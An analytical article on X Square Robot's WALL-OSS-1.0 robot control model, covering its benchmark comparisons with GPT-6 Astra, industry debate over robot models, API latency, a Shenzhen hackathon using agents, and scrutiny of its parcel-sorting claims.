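The technical report mentions no fine-tuning of Astra on X2Real demonstrations. If there was none, Astra's result is arguably more surprising than WALL-OSS-1.0's lead, because a model that X Square Robot had not adapted to the benchmark beat two models built specifically for robots. OpenAI may still have included some robot data in Astra's training.

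Small specialized models can still compete with Astra in some areas. 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion weights that Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, trained on more than 5 million examples of reasoning about physical scenes. It scored 82.0 to Astra's 69.0 on Where2Place, a test of spatial understanding, and 88.9 to Astra's 83.3 on EmbSpatial. These tests measure understanding of images and not movement, but one might expect a much larger general-purpose model to win them easily.

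### Who will build the models that control robots

If general-purpose models keep improving at this, companies such as X Square Robot may no longer have a reason to train their own models. Four speakers discussed this possibility in Shenzhen on 29 November, at the end of X Square Robot's hackathon. 雷峰网 reported the discussion, along with comments from Gan Ruyi, who leads the company's work on algorithms.

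Liang Xiaodan, the Sun Yat-sen University professor, expects the large-model companies to develop robots' general abilities and solve the hardest problems, such as understanding language, planning long tasks and handling unfamiliar objects. Robot companies would supply small models that run on the robot and the software that coordinates them. Liang's reasons are that companies such as OpenAI already buy the most robot data, and that computing power will determine how capable the models become.

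X Square Robot's scaling experiment partly supports the argument about computing power. But errors fell roughly as a power law, so each further improvement requires multiplying the computation again. A company with ten times the computing power would have an advantage, but it might not be decisive if a competitor had better recordings.

Wang Yudi, head of strategy and investment at Meituan, which has invested in X Square Robot, left the question open. Two years ago, Wang invested in the industry assuming that robots would need their own data, models and path to improvement. General-purpose models have since solved part of that problem as a by-product, which at first made Wang anxious about robot companies. Wang now argues that these models speed up the whole industry's growth, and that this matters more to an investor than which kind of model wins. That may be true for an investor who can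 back many companies, but it is less reassuring for a company that has spent heavily on one approach.

Wang Hao, X Square Robot's chief technology officer, answered that nobody can solve a concrete problem in the physical world without real-world data. Although X2Real is only a simulation, Astra's score on it casts some doubt on this claim, unless OpenAI trained Astra on robot recordings. The claim is most plausible for jobs that a robot must repeat thousands of times with few mistakes.

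Even then, a need for real-world data would not guarantee that robot companies survive, because others can buy or collect it, which handheld grippers have made easier. Takeover data are harder to buy because they record the mistakes of a particular model, but a large-model company could collect them by deploying its own robots. Google already develops both general-purpose models and robot models, and 智东西 reports that the company promotes Gemini Robotics 2 as one brain for any robot.

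Gan's more specific objection is that Astra is strong at planning but weak at fine work that depends on touch and force, such as threading a needle. This is a real limitation of a model that chooses gripper positions from pictures. But launch coverage describes WALL-OSS-1.0 as working from camera images and instructions too, and many of the handheld devices that supply this kind of data have no touch sensors. WALL-OSS-1.0's predecessor earned only 9% of the points for plugging in a charger. Both kinds of model have trouble with touch and force, and X Square Robot has not yet shown that it is closer to solving this problem.

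Control speed is the company's best argument. If a general-purpose model took ten seconds to produce each command, a task with 20 commands would involve more than three minutes of waiting, and a sliding cup would be out of reach after a single pause. WALL-OSS-1.0 needs less than 60 milliseconds per command.

A large-model company could try to get around this by distillation, which means training a small, fast model to imitate a large, slow one. Gan replied that nobody can simply compress a large model this way, because it first has to generate data on the task. That makes distillation laborious but not impossible. If a large model can do a simple task slowly, it could repeat the task a thousand times, and a small model could learn from the recordings of successful attempts. This wouldn't work for tasks the large model can't do, such as threading a needle, because there would be no successful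 attempts to learn from.

For now, the evidence favors using both kinds of model together, with a large one choosing the next step and a fast one carrying it out. Liang predicts a similar arrangement but expects the large-model companies to provide most of the intelligence. Whether they also come to supply the fast model depends largely on how much faster their models become and on who collects good data on touch and force.

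### Real workplaces or dozens of benchmarks

The speakers also disagreed about how to measure progress. Wang Hao criticized simulated rankings because a model in a simulator can stop for ten seconds to think, or go back a step after a mistake and try something else, while time in the real world does not stop or run backward. Wang Hao wants to use real workplaces as benchmarks, with software agents helping to evaluate the robots.

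The point about thinking time probably applies to Astra's test on X2Real, but developers can fix the problem without giving up simulation. They can keep the simulated clock running while the model computes, so that a conveyor belt keeps moving and a slow model misses the parcel. The real-time chunking paper did something similar by testing its method with artificial delays. A real robot can also pause while its model computes if nothing else in the scene is moving, as with a cup on a table. A time limit would penalize slow models both in simulation and on real robots.

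The objection that a simulator lets a robot go back after a mistake is weaker, at least for X2Real. Its software restores earlier states when it generates demonstrations, but not during tests. A robot under test can try again only from the situation its mistake has created, as it would in a real kitchen.

X Square Robot relies on simulation more than Wang Hao's criticism might suggest. It built X2Real and advertised Lite's rank on RoboDojo. It also says that rankings of control models produced with WALL-SS, its video-generating world model, were consistent with real-world results in more than 600 matched trials. The criticism makes most sense as a warning that simulated scores leave things out, especially delay and contact.

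Peng Xianming of SF Technology supported testing in workplaces, where a company can measure speed, accuracy and the share of items returned because the robot mishandled them, all of which matter directly to a customer. Liang objected that a single workplace is too narrow to test general ability, and that anyone can create one benchmark and do well on it. Liang wants robot developers to follow the makers of language models and run at least 60 benchmarks for each release. Wang Yudi agreed that one ranking is not enough, since a robot that is excellent at driving screws might come last at tennis.

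Running 60 benchmarks on a real robot would take 540 hours per model if each benchmark had 180 attempts, as RoboDojo's real-robot test does, and each attempt took three minutes including the reset. Liang's proposal is therefore practical mainly with simulators, which already cover a wide range of tasks. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026), for example, has 78 tasks and records the stage at which a robot fails.

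A large number of benchmarks also makes it easy to select flattering results, a danger that 雷峰网 points out. Suppose ten equally good models compete on 60 independent benchmarks and chance decides who comes first on each. The probability that a given model wins at least one is

1 − 0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 99.8%

On average it would win six, enough for an impressive announcement. Real benchmarks overlap, so the numbers would be less extreme, but a developer that can choose which results to publish will nearly always have a first place to report. Liang's proposal would work much better if developers had to name the benchmarks before testing and publish every score. Adding a few timed workplace tests would also address most of Wang Hao's objection.

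## Using the model through an API and an agent

Developers outside X Square Robot can send requests to WALL-OSS-1.0, but they cannot run it on their own computers. According to 爱范儿, researchers and companies can apply for access to WALL-API-1.0 on the company's website. They can also download from GitHub a preview of XR Harness, software that connects the model to a planning agent. ITBear reported at launch that the company had announced no firm plan to release the weights and code.

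Reports from the company's developer conference on 29 November and the following days mention no change. 智东西 reported that Wang Hao, the chief technology officer, called openness and open source one of three major changes in the industry, arguing that no single company can handle every task in the physical world. For this model, openness has so far mostly meant access to the API. Yang Qian, the chief operating officer, promised individual developers robot hardware at little or no cost and an API they can afford. Neither the launch coverage nor the conference reports give prices, usage limits or contract terms.

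The predecessor, Wall-OSS-0.5, came with downloadable weights and training code, and the LeRobot conversion could not have been made without them. With an API, the company can replace the model at any time, so a researcher may be unable to repeat an experiment a year later. Users also have to send pictures from their home or workplace off-site.

Yang said that users had complained about how hard the previous model's open weights were to deploy, and that the company spent a month improving its software and hardware in response. A small team without a machine learning engineer may well prefer an API that works on the first day.

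### What one call contains

The predecessor's published code shows what kind of information such a call has to exchange. X Square Robot's *Wall-OSS-0.5*, the model card for that release, includes a short program that asks the model for one action chunk. It runs on the user's own computer, and WALL-API-1.0 may arrange the data differently. The program supplies the following:

| Input | Form |
|---|---|
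| Instruction | "pick up the cup" |
| Gripper position | 3 numbers |
| Gripper orientation | 3 numbers |
| Gripper opening | 1 number |
| Front camera | Color picture, 448 by 448 pixels |
| Wrist camera | Color picture, 448 by 448 pixels |
| Robot configuration | A name, here "x2_normal" |

The model returns a grid of numerical targets, with one row per time step and one column per part of the movement. The user's software must then send these targets to the motors in the right order and at the right speed.

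The configuration sets how the software scales the model's output for a particular robot. With a hypothetical range of 4 centimeters in each direction, an output of 0.5 moves the gripper 2 centimeters; with a range of 10 centimeters, it moves the gripper 5. The model card lists 56 configurations, many of them for the same few arms in different datasets.

The launch coverage of WALL-API-1.0 doesn't list the robots it supports. The application page is part of the documentation for X Square Robot's Quanta X1 Pro, so that robot is the safest guess. The company advertises that it can reach from the floor to a height of 1.6 meters and supports ROS 2, a common software framework for robots. Owners of other robots may want to ask whether theirs are supported before they apply.

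An API also adds a delay that a model on the robot does not have. The total is roughly

δ = computing time + network round trip + (size of the pictures)/(upload speed)

Two uncompressed pictures of this size total 1.2 megabytes and take 193 milliseconds to upload at 50 megabits a second. Adding a 40-millisecond round trip and the 60 milliseconds of computation reported for WALL-OSS-1.0 brings the delay to 293 milliseconds, enough time for 14 commands at 50 a second. Compressing the pictures to a twentieth of their size cuts the upload to about 10 milliseconds and the total delay to 110, enough time for five commands. Real-time chunking can keep the robot moving during either delay, but the robot would react more slowly if someone moved the cup.

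A broken connection is worse than a slow one because the robot runs out of commands, within a second if a chunk covers one second. Software on the robot then has to bring the arm to a safe stop. Neither the launch coverage of the API nor the Wall-OSS-0.5 model card mentions emergency stops, limits on force or workspace, or responsibility for damage. Until the company specifies such protections, developers would be wise to limit the model's commands themselves before they reach the motors.

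### The five versions

爱范儿 reports that the API serves the whole WALL-OSS-1.0 family, without specifying whether every version is already available.

The company has published sizes only for the two lightweight versions, Lite (4 billion weights) and Nano (2 billion). At two bytes per weight, Lite needs about 8 gigabytes of memory for its weights and Nano about 4. Both could fit on a computer inside a robot and run without a network, but not if developers can reach them only through an API. It is also hard to choose between the versions because the company has not disclosed how much weaker Lite is than the full model.

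### How an agent and the model divide the work

WALL-OSS-1.0 can take a request such as "clear the table" directly, but developers can also use an agent to direct it. An agent is software in which a general-purpose model, such as GPT-6 Astra, pursues a goal by choosing an action, looking at the result and choosing again. A harness is the program around that model that manages its tools, memory and checks. 中金在线 presents XR Harness as a way to call the robot's skills in plain language, while ITBear describes it as a framework for evaluating agents.

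The agent looks at the scene and picks the next step. It sends the step to WALL-OSS-1.0 as an instruction, and the model moves the arm. The agent then checks new pictures to decide whether to continue, repeat the step or change the plan.

The level of detail in an instruction affects how work is divided between the agent and the model. WALL-OSS-1.0 was trained on labels at four levels of detail, so it can accept anything from a whole task to a short movement. "Clear the table" requires the model to keep track of what it has already done. "Move the right gripper forward 20 centimeters" requires the agent to judge distances, which the model does faster and probably better. An instruction between these, such as "pick up the cup", usually lets the agent track progress and the model judge distances, which is the part each does best.

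The wording of instructions also matters. Two second-year students at the hackathon, who were trying to put small pills into a bottle, found that the robot did better when each sentence mentioned only one object. In this invented example, an agent following that advice might send these four instructions for a table with a cup and a paper napkin.

| Instruction | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| "Pick up the cup" | There are two cups, and the model takes the full one |
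| "Put it in the sink" | The cup lands on the edge, and the agent counts the step as done |
| "Pick up the napkin" | The gripper slides over the flat paper |
| "Drop it in the bin" | The agent has mistaken a laundry basket for the bin |

The first and third errors happen during execution, although a clearer instruction might have prevented the mix-up between the cups. The agent causes the fourth error by misreading the scene. It also fails to notice the second, which therefore becomes a lasting failure.

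A simple calculation shows how much the agent's checking is worth. Let *p* be the chance that the model carries out an instruction correctly and *d* the chance that the agent notices a failure. If the agent orders one retry whenever it notices, the chance of completing a step is

*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*

If each step succeeds with probability *p* = 0.8 and the agent doesn't check the results, the robot completes all four steps 41% of the time. This rises to 60% if the agent notices half of the failures and retries each of those steps once, and to 79% if it notices nine out of ten. The last two figures would be lower if a step that failed once were more likely to fail again.

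### Thirty teams in Shenzhen

X Square Robot publicly tested this arrangement at a hackathon in Shenzhen in late November. It selected 30 teams from nearly 2,000 applicants and gave them robots and access to WALL-OSS-1.0 through the API. The teams could not collect data for their tasks or fine-tune the model. In 48 hours they submitted nearly 150 tasks, including folding clothes, scanning goods and boiling dumplings.

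Wang Hao said that the fastest task was running within ten minutes, whereas a task used to take two or three days and several hundred recordings, 雷峰网 reported. Wang described this as 100 times faster. That is about right if a working day is eight hours, but it compares the fastest case with a typical one. Thirty teams had 48 hours for 150 tasks, an average of 9.6 hours per task, including sleep. Taking several hours, with no recording or training, is still a large improvement.

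The number of tasks is weak evidence of how often the robots succeeded. Teams agreed on their tasks and steps with the organizers beforehand, and at least one team tried several on the robot before choosing. They had good reason to avoid tasks the model could not do. The reports also do not state how many of the submitted tasks worked reliably.

Teams practiced on one leaderboard and competed on another, with more points for harder tasks. Judges moved objects, changed the background and interfered with the robot during attempts. The winners, Liu Yuankui and Mohamed Sobhy from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, had registered to fold a black short-sleeved shirt but were given a gray long-sleeved one. Their agent monitored progress and triggered a new attempt when a grasp failed. Liu had expected a depth camera, which measures distances, and was surprised by how well the model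 judged space from ordinary pictures, according to 中金在线's *48小时提交150个复杂具身任务，自变量举办“全球最高水平黑客松”，高校共建埋下行业生态种子* (2026).

Wall-OSS-0.5 did badly at folding towels without fine-tuning, so the shirt result suggests improvement. However, the tasks differ, and Wall-OSS-0.5 had no agent to tell it to retry.

### What the teams had to add

Some teams needed very little software of their own. One found that one simple sentence was enough for decent folding and adopted the motto "Less Harness, More Policy", meaning fewer added rules and more freedom for the robot model. 快科技's *机器人开始求签了 年轻人还想让它干点什么？* (2026), which describes several teams' methods, also reports that a robot had difficulty passing a broom between its arms, put it back on the table and picked it up again. The team first thought this was a mistake, then noticed that the table steadied the broom and made the second grasp firmer.

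Other teams used the model for most of a movement and geometric calculations for the critical part. A Tsinghua University team wanted the robot to load spools of plastic into a 3D printer. The heavy, smooth spools slipped when the gripper held them from the sides, but grasping the rim from above or at an angle worked better. So the team calculated the gripper's pose with 3D vision and allowed the model's movements only if they matched such a grasp. This filter ran mainly during the approach to the spool, and the model controlled the rest of the movement.

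A team from Hunan University had the robot fit puzzle pieces into slots with a gap of about a millimeter or less. The team used OpenCV, a standard image-processing library, to find the edges and align each piece, and called the model to grasp pieces and recover from interference. The team won a second prize, but team member Lan Sifan told 第一财经 that the planner and the robot model were not coordinated closely enough. For example, the planner would correctly choose the green triangle, but the robot would sometimes place the wrong piece.

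A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University had similar trouble with a tote bag. Its agent, based on Astra, told the robot to close the zip, but the robot sometimes picked something up and put it down elsewhere instead. Team member Cai Yishuai suspected that the model was biased toward the kind of task it had learned best, or that the instruction was not precise enough. On another attempt, the robot pulled the zip back to where it had started. An agent can detect such errors and reword its instructions, but it cannot teach the model new movements.

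Tools and liquids caused more problems. The team boiling dumplings had to stop a long-handled ladle from turning in the gripper, keep the robot from treating the water's resistance as an obstacle, and track dumplings that drifted whenever the ladle stirred the pot. Another team's robot could throw a pair of crescent-shaped fortune-telling blocks, which the team described to the model as half-moons, but it could not shake a single stick out of a cup.

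Developers who spoke to 雷峰网 rated the model highly and said it exceeded their expectations in fine manipulation and in coping with interference and varied surroundings. Their opinion has some value because they had worked with the robot for two days, but they were also guests at the company's event, competing for its prizes, and some students saw the hackathon as a help in finding a job. The failures with zips and puzzle pieces qualify the praise for fine manipulation.

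X Square Robot's Gan Ruyi told 证券时报 (*超级赛道火了！机器人公司扎堆办黑客松*, 2026) that hackathon entrants no longer need to have trained a model, as long as they understand agents well. But Gan also told 第一财经 that the current model and an agent cannot solve real deployment problems by themselves, and that the company is considering adding fine-tuning to the API. Without fine-tuning, a developer whose robot keeps missing the zip can change the instructions, the agent or the geometry around the model, but not the model itself.

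## Sorting parcels after about ten hours of data

X Square Robot fine-tuned WALL-OSS-1.0 for an industrial customer. The model works on a parcel-sorting line, where it turns parcels over, aligns their barcodes and picks out irregular items, according to the company's announcement on 中金在线. In the announcement, the company describes the customer as a leading Chinese logistics company but does not name it.

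Sorting machines scan each parcel's label and then send the parcel toward its destination. Trucks leave parcels in heaps, so workers have to separate them, turn the labels toward the scanner and put them on the conveyor one by one. In an August statement, X Square Robot (2026) called this step parcel induction and described it as dull, dirty and dangerous work with high staff turnover. A badly placed parcel may not scan, and then someone has to handle it again.

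### Why parcels are hard for a robot

Unlike a cup, a soft bag of clothes folds and slides when a gripper closes around it, and it can hide its own label. In a heap, boxes and bags overlap, and each pick moves the others.

Different parcels also need different movements. *国产具身智能创全球新纪录！以30%成本跑赢 Figure AI 45%效率，聪明的具身大脑成关键* (梦瑶, 2026) describes how an earlier X Square Robot system handled each kind. It flipped small parcels quickly, using their momentum, but turned heavy ones slowly and in stages. It lifted large boxes with both arms or pushed them from the side. It spread out soft bags before looking for the label, and separated stacked parcels before picking them up.

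A skilled worker handles about 900 parcels an hour, or one every four seconds, according to *深圳自变量机器人，把美国机器人一哥踢进斩杀线！145%效率，成本只有三成* (2026), an article that a user uploaded to the Chinese news site 凤凰网. With one-second action chunks like those of Wall-OSS-0.5, a robot working at that pace would have four chunks to find a parcel, grasp it, turn it and let go.

For this work, the company uses simple grippers that only open and close. Gan Ruyi, its head of algorithms, argues that they require a more capable model than a five-fingered hand does, because the hand can correct a poor grasp by moving a finger. That is plausible for grasping, but such grippers are also much easier to control.

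### What the ten-hour claim compares

According to the announcement, WALL-OSS-1.0 needed about ten hours of data from the line to reach "production level", while an approach without pretraining needs more than 1,000 hours. An operator who records eight hours a day would collect ten hours of data in just over one day, but would need more than 125 days to collect over 1,000 hours.

The announcement doesn't define "production level". It could mean the speed of a human worker, a maximum error rate or simply the customer's approval. The definition matters because the advantage of pretraining depends on how good the robot has to be. If *H*₀(*q*) is the number of hours that a model without pretraining needs to reach quality *q*, and *H*₁(*q*) the number that a pretrained model needs, the saving is

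*R*(*q*) = *H*₀(*q*)/*H*₁(*q*)

A single ratio between two models' data needs means little without the accuracy at which it was measured. As an invented example, suppose the pretrained model sorts 90% of parcels correctly after one hour of data and 98% after ten, while the other model needs 400 and 1,000 hours to reach the same levels. The other model then needs 400 times as much data to reach 90%, but 100 times as much to reach 98%.

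It is also unclear what "without pretraining" means. The other model might have started with random weights or as a VLM that had never been trained on movement. The VLM is closer to what a competitor would use and would probably need less data. The launch coverage also doesn't specify whether the company trained such a model for 1,000 hours or estimated the number.

ITBear notes that how the company counted the hours still needs confirmation. Ten hours of data would cover 9,000 parcels at a skilled worker's pace, but only 2,000 at a slow teleoperation pace of 200 an hour. The ten hours might include all recordings or only those that passed the quality checks, and they might leave out corrections operators made after the robot started work.

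The largest uncertainty is how much parcel data the model had been trained on before the ten hours. Sorting packages was one of the "seen" tasks of Wall-OSS-0.5, and the company's robots were handling parcels in its data-collection factory about a year before the launch, according to 雷峰网. By August 2026 an earlier model, WALL-B, was also running on a live parcel-sorting line, according to X Square Robot (2026). If pretraining for WALL-OSS-1.0 included recordings from any of this work, the ten hours came on top of much more parcel data. The company could settle this by removing all parcel recordings from pretraining and repeating the test.

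Even if the ratio is right, it leaves out the recordings used for pretraining. Each new job saves about 990 hours of recording, so if pretraining used 300,000 hours, it would take about 300 such jobs to make up for them. The financial balance is better than that, because handheld recordings are cheap and the same model can also be useful outside warehouses. A customer with one line, though, only needs to record about ten hours, because the pretraining is already done.

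### Moving to another line

According to ITBear, the company also claims that the model keeps more than 90% of its sorting speed and success rate after a move to another line. ITBear does not say how many lines the company tried, how much they differed or whether the model was given new data from them. A second line in the same building, with the same scanners and lighting, would be a much easier test than a line in another city.

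The wording could mean a success rate above 90%, or 90% of the original success rate. These two meanings imply different numbers of failures. The table is based on the assumptions that a robot attempts 900 parcels an hour on the first line and succeeds with 98% of them, and that both numbers fall to 90% of their original values.

| | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels attempted per hour | 900 | 810 |
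| Success rate | 98% | 88.2% |
| Parcels sorted correctly per hour | 882 | 714 |
| Failures per hour | 18 | 96 |

The robot would sort 19% fewer parcels correctly, but workers would have more than five times as many failures to deal with. It would not be ready for regular use, though it would be a good starting point for another few hours of fine-tuning.

### The August demonstration

The public evidence of how fast the company's robots can sort predates WALL-OSS-1.0. On 12 August 2026, X Square Robot streamed a one-hour test on X and YouTube in which a system running WALL-B handled 1,816 parcels, about one every two seconds. The reported accuracy was over 98%, which would mean at most 36 errors.

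The system had two robot arms with standard grippers. According to 梦瑶, cartons, soft bags, cylinders and foam-packed fresh food arrived on the belt in random order and positions, and the robot worked without human intervention or a breakdown. The positions were meant to imitate a real warehouse, which suggests the company staged the test rather than filming a customer's normal shift. Parcels are also easier to reach on a belt than in the heaps the company's statement describes.

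Chinese coverage compared the result with a May livestream by Figure AI, a US company that makes humanoid robots. Later in August, X Square Robot ran a longer test at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, again with WALL-B.

| | Figure AI, May | X Square Robot, 12 August | X Square Robot, Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 200 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours 14 minutes |
| Parcels | Nearly 250,000 | 1,816 | 10,000 |
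| Parcels per hour | 1,248 | 1,816 | 1,911 |
| Hardware | Three humanoids working in shifts | Two arms with grippers | Not specified |
| Type of parcel | Mostly regular, according to 梦瑶 | Mixed | Mixed |

X Square Robot's system was about 46% faster than Figure AI's on 12 August, but its average covers one hour and Figure AI's covers 200. A longer run has many more chances for jams, overheating and other faults. Even so, at its August pace, X Square Robot's system could stand still for 31% of the time and still match Figure AI's average. The Beijing run makes it less likely that the August pace was a lucky hour, though Figure AI's run was 38 times as long as the Beijing one.

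The claim that the system costs only about 30% as much as its US counterpart is weaker, because 凤凰网 attributes it to an internal X Square Robot estimate and gives no prices. If it is correct, the hardware cost per parcel of hourly capacity would be about a fifth of Figure AI's (0.30/1.455). That would be a good reason to choose two arms for a sorting line. A humanoid's extra cost could pay off only if it also did other jobs that need legs or fingers.

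These speeds are not far from those in working centers. Robots at China Post's mail center in Guangzhou sort up to 1,200 parcels an hour, according to Xinhua's *China's AI Robots Sort Up to 1,200 Parcels an Hour* (2026). The center processes about 6.5 million items a day. Passing each item through one robot would take about 226 robots working at that maximum speed around the clock.

### What SF Technology saw

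Peng Xianming, the large-model specialist from SF Technology who spoke at the Shenzhen panel, offers a customer's point of view. When Peng visited X Square Robot's data-collection factory a year earlier, the robots handled about 200 parcels an hour and their hands shook. Peng now describes their movements as very smooth and their speed as close to a human worker's.

SF and X Square Robot work together, but 雷峰网 does not say that SF is the customer in the launch announcement. Peng may have been describing a different line or an earlier model.

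Peng's account is useful because it comes from someone who knows sorting lines, although SF has an interest in the partnership. Peng describes the robots as nearly as fast as people, whereas in the August livestream they were twice as fast, assuming a person sorts 900 parcels an hour. The robots may be about half as fast in ordinary work as in a demonstration, SF's workers may sort more than 900 parcels an hour, or Peng may have had a harder job in mind.

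雷峰网 credits pretraining for the improvement. Going from 200 parcels an hour to 900 would be a 4.5-fold increase. Better arms, faster software and another year of parcel data could all have contributed.

Peng's warning about demonstrations with empty boxes, plain labels and neat positions is also a good test of X Square Robot's demonstrations, though Peng directed it at an unnamed foreign company. The August livestream does better on the variety and position of the parcels, but the reports do not mention how heavy the boxes were or whether the labels were as messy as those on a real line. A month of records from the customer's line would be more informative than either company's livestream.

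### Eighteen robots on one graphics card

X Square Robot says a single Nvidia Blackwell graphics card can run 18 robots at once on a logistics line. Blackwell chips range from gaming cards to far more expensive data-center processors, and ITBear doesn't specify which card or which version of WALL-OSS-1.0 the company used.

The number is surprisingly high given the model's speed. 爱范儿 puts one calculation at just under 60 milliseconds. If the card served the robots one after another, a full round would take

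18 × 60 ms = 1,080 ms

Each robot would get a new action chunk about once a second. If each chunk covered one second of motion, the robot would run out of commands before the next chunk arrived. At August's pace, it would get a new observation of the scene only about twice per parcel.

The company therefore probably processes requests from several robots together, which uses the card more efficiently, or runs one of the smaller versions. If a batch of six requests took 120 milliseconds, for instance, the card could handle requests from all 18 robots in 360 milliseconds.

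Sharing a card between robots saves little money per parcel. Suppose a card costs $9,000 and runs for 20 hours a day for three years. It would cost 41 cents an hour for a single robot, or 2.3 cents an hour per robot if 18 shared it. At 900 parcels an hour, the saving is less than a twentieth of a cent per parcel. The arms, their installation and the workers who deal with failures probably matter more to the customer.

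If a worker needs ten seconds for each failed parcel, 18 robots with 18 failures an hour each would create 54 minutes of work per hour, almost a full-time job. At the rate of the second line in the earlier example, 96 failures an hour per robot, the same 18 robots would create enough work for about five people. Some centers may send unread parcels around the conveyor again, which would reduce this work but take up capacity.

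If 18 robots share one card, a broken card also stops all of them, and together they handle 16,200 parcels an hour at human speed. A spare card would add $500 per robot at the price assumed here, so most operators would presumably buy one.

### A narrow job and a general promise

The robots on this line needed data from it, although the announcement's headline mentions both robots that need no demonstrations and their arrival on real production lines. Without fine-tuning, WALL-OSS-1.0 succeeded at 55.1% of new tasks. A robot with that success rate would fail with about 400 of the 900 parcels it attempted in an hour.

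The sorting line is therefore evidence for a different benefit of pretraining, which is that a model needs less data to learn a particular job. Developers have long pretrained robot models for this reason. A hundredfold reduction in data would be unusually large, and it could make robots affordable for jobs too small to justify months of recording. It would help much less in homes, where even ten hours of data per task is too much.

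X Square Robot has not published how well WALL-OSS-1.0 sorted parcels before it was trained on data from the line, so it is unclear how much the model had to learn from the roughly ten hours of data.
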